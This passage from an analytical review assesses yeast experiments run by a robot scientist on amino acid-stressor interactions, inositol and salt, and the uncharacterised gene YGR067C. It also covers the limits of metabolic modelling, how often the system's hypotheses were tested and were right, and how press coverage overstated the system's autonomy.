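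Proline, the negative control, would not have revealed such an effect because it takes up very few protons at this acidity. The explanation would also fit the article's report that aminoadipate levels did not rise inside the cells. But it fails if the laboratory used the free acid or adjusted its stock solution to a low pH.

Testing in a buffered medium, which holds the pH steady, would settle the question. The researchers would need to raise the dose of formic acid to keep the amount of uncharged acid the same, since a milder pH would otherwise remove most of the stress. pH matters for other weak acids too. *Establishing Saccharomyces cerevisiae as a host for renewable acrylic acid production* reports that acrylic acid inhibited yeast more strongly at pH 5 and 6 than at 6.5.

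### A general benefit of amino acids

Two other amino acids, glutamate and its control, also improved growth in formic acid. Perhaps almost any amino acid helps, for example by saving cells the energy needed to make their own. This would fit the finding by Zeng and colleagues that stressed cells make some amino acids more slowly.

Proline had no effect on the same plate, which counts against a general benefit from extra amino acids. However, yeast hardly breaks down proline when it has ammonium, so proline may not represent amino acids in general. Extra amino acids can also do harm, which any general benefit would have to outweigh. Ruiz, van ’t Klooster and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Growth Inhibition by Amino Acids in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* that every amino acid used in proteins slows yeast growth if enough of it enters the cell. They showed this in strains with extra transport proteins,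 and some of these strains grew poorly with as little as 0.5 mM of a single amino acid.

To test the idea, researchers could grow yeast in formic acid with aminoadipate and several amino acids that it readily uses, all at the same dose and on the same plate.

### Overlapping toxicity

The interaction may also mean that formic acid makes aminoadipate less harmful, rather than the reverse. This could happen in at least two ways. Yeast uses the difference in charge and acidity across its membrane to take up amino acids, and formic acid weakens that difference, so less aminoadipate may enter. Lys2 also needs ATP and NADPH to make the toxic semialdehyde, so a cell short of both would make less of it.

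This explanation needs the fewest new assumptions, because both substances are toxic and biologists know roughly why. That does not show that the interaction arose this way, and nobody has reported how much aminoadipate or semialdehyde the stressed cells contained. Measuring the uptake of labelled aminoadipate with and without formic acid would test the first possibility.

### What a lys2 mutant could show

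A strain without LYS2 can't convert aminoadipate into lysine or the toxic semialdehyde, but it can still use aminoadipate to make glutamate. Testing this strain alongside the lysine and buffer experiments would distinguish all five explanations. The table shows whether each explanation predicts a positive interaction with formic acid.

| Explanation | Normal yeast with lysine instead of aminoadipate | Normal yeast with aminoadipate in buffered medium | lys2 mutant with aminoadipate |
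|---|---|---|---|
| Lysine | Yes | Yes | No |
| Glutamate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acidity | No | No | Yes |
| General benefit of amino acids | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overlapping toxicity | No | Yes | No |

The predictions assume that only one explanation is right. If more than one is partly right, an interaction would weaken but not disappear. The lysine should be the hydrochloride salt, because pure lysine is alkaline and would neutralise some of the acid. The lys2 mutant also needs added lysine to live, and that lysine could change how the cells respond to formic acid. The researchers would therefore have to give normal yeast the same small amount of lysine and check that aminoadipate still interacts with the acid. If it does not, the mutant's result would not help explain the original finding.

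## What do the findings add to yeast biology?

The study adds observed interactions and reusable data, but little explanation, because Brunnsåker and colleagues tested none of the mechanisms they suggest. Two other yeast studies from the same group, on the nutrient inositol and on a gene of unknown function, are useful comparisons.

### Interactions between amino acids and stressors are common

Including the negative controls, which were meant only as a check, the laboratory tested 16 pairs of a supplement and a stressor, and at least 12 of the pairs interacted significantly. Seven of the eight protein-building amino acids tested changed how yeast coped with at least one stressor, while proline had no clear effect. Brunnsåker lists a similar conclusion among the biological insights of the thesis, that "many" amino acids interact with common compounds. There is more data for this general pattern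 than for any single pair, although chance or the shape of the growth curves may explain some of the interactions.

The pattern matters to anyone who measures stress resistance in yeast. BY4741, a widely used laboratory strain, cannot make histidine, leucine or methionine, so researchers must add them to its medium. In the Chalmers experiments, leucine made acetic acid more harmful. Laboratories usually add much less leucine than the 10 mM tested, but two groups that use different amounts could still get different results for how well the same strain tolerates the acid.

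### Inositol and salt

In most of the Chalmers experiments, the yeast could already make the supplement itself. The group's inositol study avoided this problem. *Ontology-based box embeddings and knowledge graphs for predicting phenotypic traits* (Kronström, Brunnsåker and colleagues, 2025) reports a link between inositol use and resistance to osmotic stress. *Graph Neural Network based Hierarchy-Aware Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs* (Kronström, Gower and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account.

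The hypothesis came from a shortlist of trait pairs, ranked by how much they influenced a model's predictions of yeast growth. The link between inositol and table salt came third. The researchers rejected the top two pairs because they involved bleomycin, a cancer drug that damages DNA.

They tested a strain that cannot make inositol because it lacks the gene INO1, so the amount in the medium limited how much the cells could have. Eve grew six to eight cultures of each mixture for up to 24 hours. The table shows the average AUC in thousands, calculated from the coefficients that Kronström and colleagues report.

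| Inositol | No salt | 0.3 M salt | 0.6 M salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 mM | 97.3 | 87.8 | 66.7 |
| 0.05 mM | 85.5 | 89.1 | 75.8 |
| 0.25 mM | 82.7 | 86.6 | 74.8 |

The stronger salt solution cut growth by 31% at the lowest dose of inositol, but by only 10–11% at the two higher doses. Both interactions were significant (p = 0.027 and 0.021), but neither was significant at 0.3 M salt.

The table supports a weaker claim than Kronström and colleagues' conclusion that inositol rescued the cells from salt stress. More than half of the interaction at 0.05 mM arises because inositol reduced growth when there was no salt, which is odd in a strain that needs inositol. In strong salt, raising inositol from 0.01 to 0.05 mM increased the AUC by about 9,000, but the reported confidence intervals imply a range of roughly −4,000 to +22,000, so the gain could be due to chance. Raising inositol another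 fivefold, to 0.25 mM, brought no further benefit, although Brunnsåker's thesis describes the rescue as dose-dependent.

The strain also belongs to the BY4741 family and needs histidine, leucine and methionine, but the published ingredients of its medium do not include them. The researchers presumably added them, in unknown amounts.

Kronström and colleagues suggest the explanation is that inositol stabilises cell membranes, which salt puts under stress. They base this on earlier research and did not examine the membranes. Like the interaction between arginine and caffeine, the one between inositol and salt therefore has a plausible but untested mechanism. The inositol experiment's design is better in one respect, because using a strain that depends on the medium for a nutrient lets researchers test a shortage directly. Brunnsåker and colleagues could not do this when they reversed the arginine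 and glutamine hypotheses.

### YGR067C, a gene of unknown function

About 880 of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes have no known function. Bjurström, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists*, studied one of them, YGR067C. Its protein contains a structure called a zinc finger, similar to one in Adr1, a protein that switches on genes for respiration. The researchers therefore suspected that YGR067C helps to control the diauxic shift, in which yeast runs out of glucose and starts to respire the ethanol it made earlier by fermentation.

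Eve grew a strain without YGR067C alongside BY4741. The medium had 1.25 grams of glucose per litre, a sixteenth of the amount in the Chalmers amino acid experiments, so that the cells would use it up early. The researchers took samples after 12 hours, when the cells should still have been using glucose, and after 24 hours, when they should have switched to ethanol. They measured gene activity by sequencing RNA, which cells copy from active genes, and measured metabolites by mass spectrometry.

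The strain without YGR067C grew faster. Its maximum growth rate was 0.450 per hour, compared with 0.402 for BY4741, so it doubled about every 92 minutes instead of every 103. After 24 hours its optical density was 28% higher (both p = 0.0001).

At 12 hours, three groups of respiration genes were less active in the deletion strain. The affected genes included several that yeast needs to turn ethanol into energy and cell material. The genes that direct the products of glucose towards respiration or fermentation did not change significantly. At 24 hours, none of the three groups differed significantly, but the cells contained about seven times as much NAD⁺ and NADH, two forms of a molecule that carries electrons in respiration.

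Bjurström and colleagues propose, based on this pattern, that YGR067C switches on the genes for using ethanol before the glucose runs out. Cells without YGR067C may put less into preparing for the shift to ethanol and more into growth.

This finding comes closer to a mechanism than either the amino acid study or the inositol study. The researchers linked one gene to a specific set of others at a particular stage of growth, and the direction of the change matched their hypothesis. Growth measurements alone would have shown that the deletion strain did better, but not where to look for the reason.

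The explanation is incomplete. Bjurström and colleagues did not put the gene back to see whether normal growth returned, so they call the causal link provisional. A second, unnoticed mutation in the strain could be responsible. They also did not measure the glucose and ethanol in the medium, and the faster-growing strain may have been at a later stage of growth than BY4741 when they took the samples. They could identify only 14 of the 85 metabolites relevant to the hypothesis, and only nine passed quality control. They did not test whether the protein binds to the genes it supposedly controls.

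### What can the Saccharomyces Genome Database use?

The database attaches each trait to a gene. The YGR067C result fits this format, since "increased growth rate" can go straight into the gene's record. The amino acid results do not fit, because all the experiments used the same strain and varied its food. The only missing gene was HO, and recording under HO that arginine worsens caffeine stress would wrongly suggest that the gene was involved.

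Brunnsåker and colleagues' vocabulary of "organism states" could solve this problem, but the database's curators would have to adopt it, or something like it, before users could search for nutrient effects alongside gene effects. Until then, a biologist who looks up caffeine there will find the deletion strains that are sensitive to it but has no standard way to find the effect of arginine.

### Why Yeast9 cannot reproduce the harmful interactions

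The metabolic model Yeast9 is less suited to these findings than it might seem. Researchers usually run it with flux balance analysis, which looks for the set of reaction rates that gives the fastest growth:

maximise c·v, subject to Sv = 0 and l ≤ v ≤ u

Here v is the list of reaction rates and c selects the growth rate. S gives the number of molecules of each metabolite that every reaction makes or uses, so Sv = 0 means no metabolite builds up or runs out. The limits l and u set how fast each reaction can go, including nutrient uptake.

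Adding arginine to the simulated medium only raises the limit on arginine uptake. Every set of reaction rates that was possible before is still possible, so the predicted maximum growth cannot fall. The standard method therefore cannot reproduce the harm that arginine did when combined with caffeine, or that glutamate did when combined with spermine. It also cannot represent the accumulation of a toxic intermediate, which is probably what makes aminoadipate harmful.

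Gene regulation is another gap. YGR067C is not in Yeast9, so Bjurström and colleagues simulated its loss 500 times, each time removing a small random set of respiration reactions. The simulations predicted the direction of change correctly for only 23% of genes in the glucose phase and 19% in the ethanol phase. The researchers recommend hybrid models that combine metabolism with signalling and gene regulation. The amino acid interactions could be used to test such a model. For example, a model that included TORC1 should be able to predict whether arginine makes caffeine more or less harmful.

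### Could the results help to breed tolerant strains?

The Chalmers experiments show which nutrient to add to yeast, but not which gene a breeder should change. Added lysine protected yeast against concentrated sugar, yet deletion strains with more lysine tended to tolerate the sugar less well. Until someone explains this discrepancy, a high-lysine strain is as likely to fail as to help. Adding lysine to the medium is the more direct application, but the protective dose of 10 mM is about 1.5 grams per litre, which may cost too much for large-scale fermentation.

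YGR067C is a more obvious target. Bjurström and colleagues cite earlier work in which yeast that evolved to use methanol had acquired shortened versions of the gene's protein, so losing the gene's function may help cells adapt to an unusual food. We don't know whether losing it would raise industrial yields, because the experiment ended before the cells had used up their ethanol.

### Data that other researchers can reuse

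The laboratory recorded a growth curve and a metabolite profile for each of its 640 experimental cultures. The data complement the 2016 measurements by Mülleder and colleagues, which covered many strains but no stress conditions. A biologist interested in spermine, for instance, could check which metabolites changed with it before planning an experiment.

The public files also include the failed predictions, which researchers often leave unpublished. Anyone developing a better way to choose hypotheses needs both failures and successes to test it on.

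The metabolite data give relative amounts, not concentrations, so they cannot show how much arginine a cell contained. For some forms of the amino acids, there was also no measured value for how they travel through the spectrometer's gas, so the software used a predicted one. A surprising change in one metabolite therefore needs to be confirmed with a pure sample of that metabolite.

Researchers can also reuse the list of 1,933 hypotheses as a source of ideas. A laboratory that already works on lithium could look up the amino acids linked to it and test several at little extra cost. The predictions of whether an amino acid would help or harm were often wrong, so it seems best to treat each entry as a pair worth testing without assuming the predicted effect.

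### Eight hypotheses out of 1,933

The researchers evaluated eight of the original hypotheses, or 0.41%, and two of the predictions held.

Two successes in eight tests are too little data to estimate precisely how many of the 1,933 hypotheses are true. Even if the eight were a random sample, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 3% to 65%, or roughly 60 to 1,260 correct hypotheses.

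The sample was also not random. The system favoured the links with the highest weights, which may be more reliable than the rest, and the researchers tested only hypotheses about stress resistance that suited their laboratory. Some of the failures are doubtful because the supplement did not accumulate.

Coverage is less thin when measured by pairs of amino acids and stressors. Twenty amino acids and seven stressors make 140 possible pairs, and the laboratory tested 15 of them, or 11%. Those experiments give some evidence of how often amino acids and stressors interact, but very little of how often the system's hypotheses are right.

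### How the paper, the university and the press describe the findings

Brunnsåker and colleagues make fairly modest claims about most of the biology. For example, they call the interaction between glutamate and spermine "previously underexplored". Their boldest biological claim is that they showed "for the first time" that aminoadipate protects yeast from formic acid, but this is also one of their least certain results. They are more ambitious about the technology, and write that it lays the groundwork for discovery at "unprecedented scale and rigour", though their study was small, with only eight plates of yeast.

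The university's announcement emphasizes the machine more than the yeast. In it, Tiukova says the AI scientist "actively generates new scientific knowledge", and King predicts that autonomous laboratories will investigate biology much faster than is possible today. Wik gives no figures for speed and does not mention that most of the predictions failed. Readers cannot tell from the announcement what the new knowledge is or how certain it is.

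Press coverage claimed more. Euronews wrote that the system can carry out the full scientific process with minimal human input. Gubailovsky, in *«ИИ-исследователь» самостоятельно выдвигает гипотезы и ставит биологические эксперименты с помощью роботов* (Russian for "'AI researcher' independently proposes hypotheses and runs biological experiments with robots"), wrote that the algorithm not only helps people but also poses important biological questions itself and corrects its ideas in light of new results. In the study, people decided what form the questions could take, and the system only once used its results to form a new hypothesis.

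Evertiq contrasted the system with AI that only analyses existing data. The contrast is fair for the robotic experiments but not for the 1,933 hypotheses, which all came from existing data. The headline was about research done entirely by a robot, but the article also includes the researchers' view that people must still set priorities, interpret the results and take responsibility for ethics.

### Has anyone outside the group assessed the results?

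The announcement quotes only Tiukova and King, who both co-wrote the study. Evertiq repeats their comments and quotes no outside scientist. Kronström and colleagues cite the 2025 preprint as an example of computer-generated hypotheses, but all five of them also co-wrote the yeast study. These sources therefore provide no independent judgement of the findings, and none reports that another laboratory has repeated any of the experiments.
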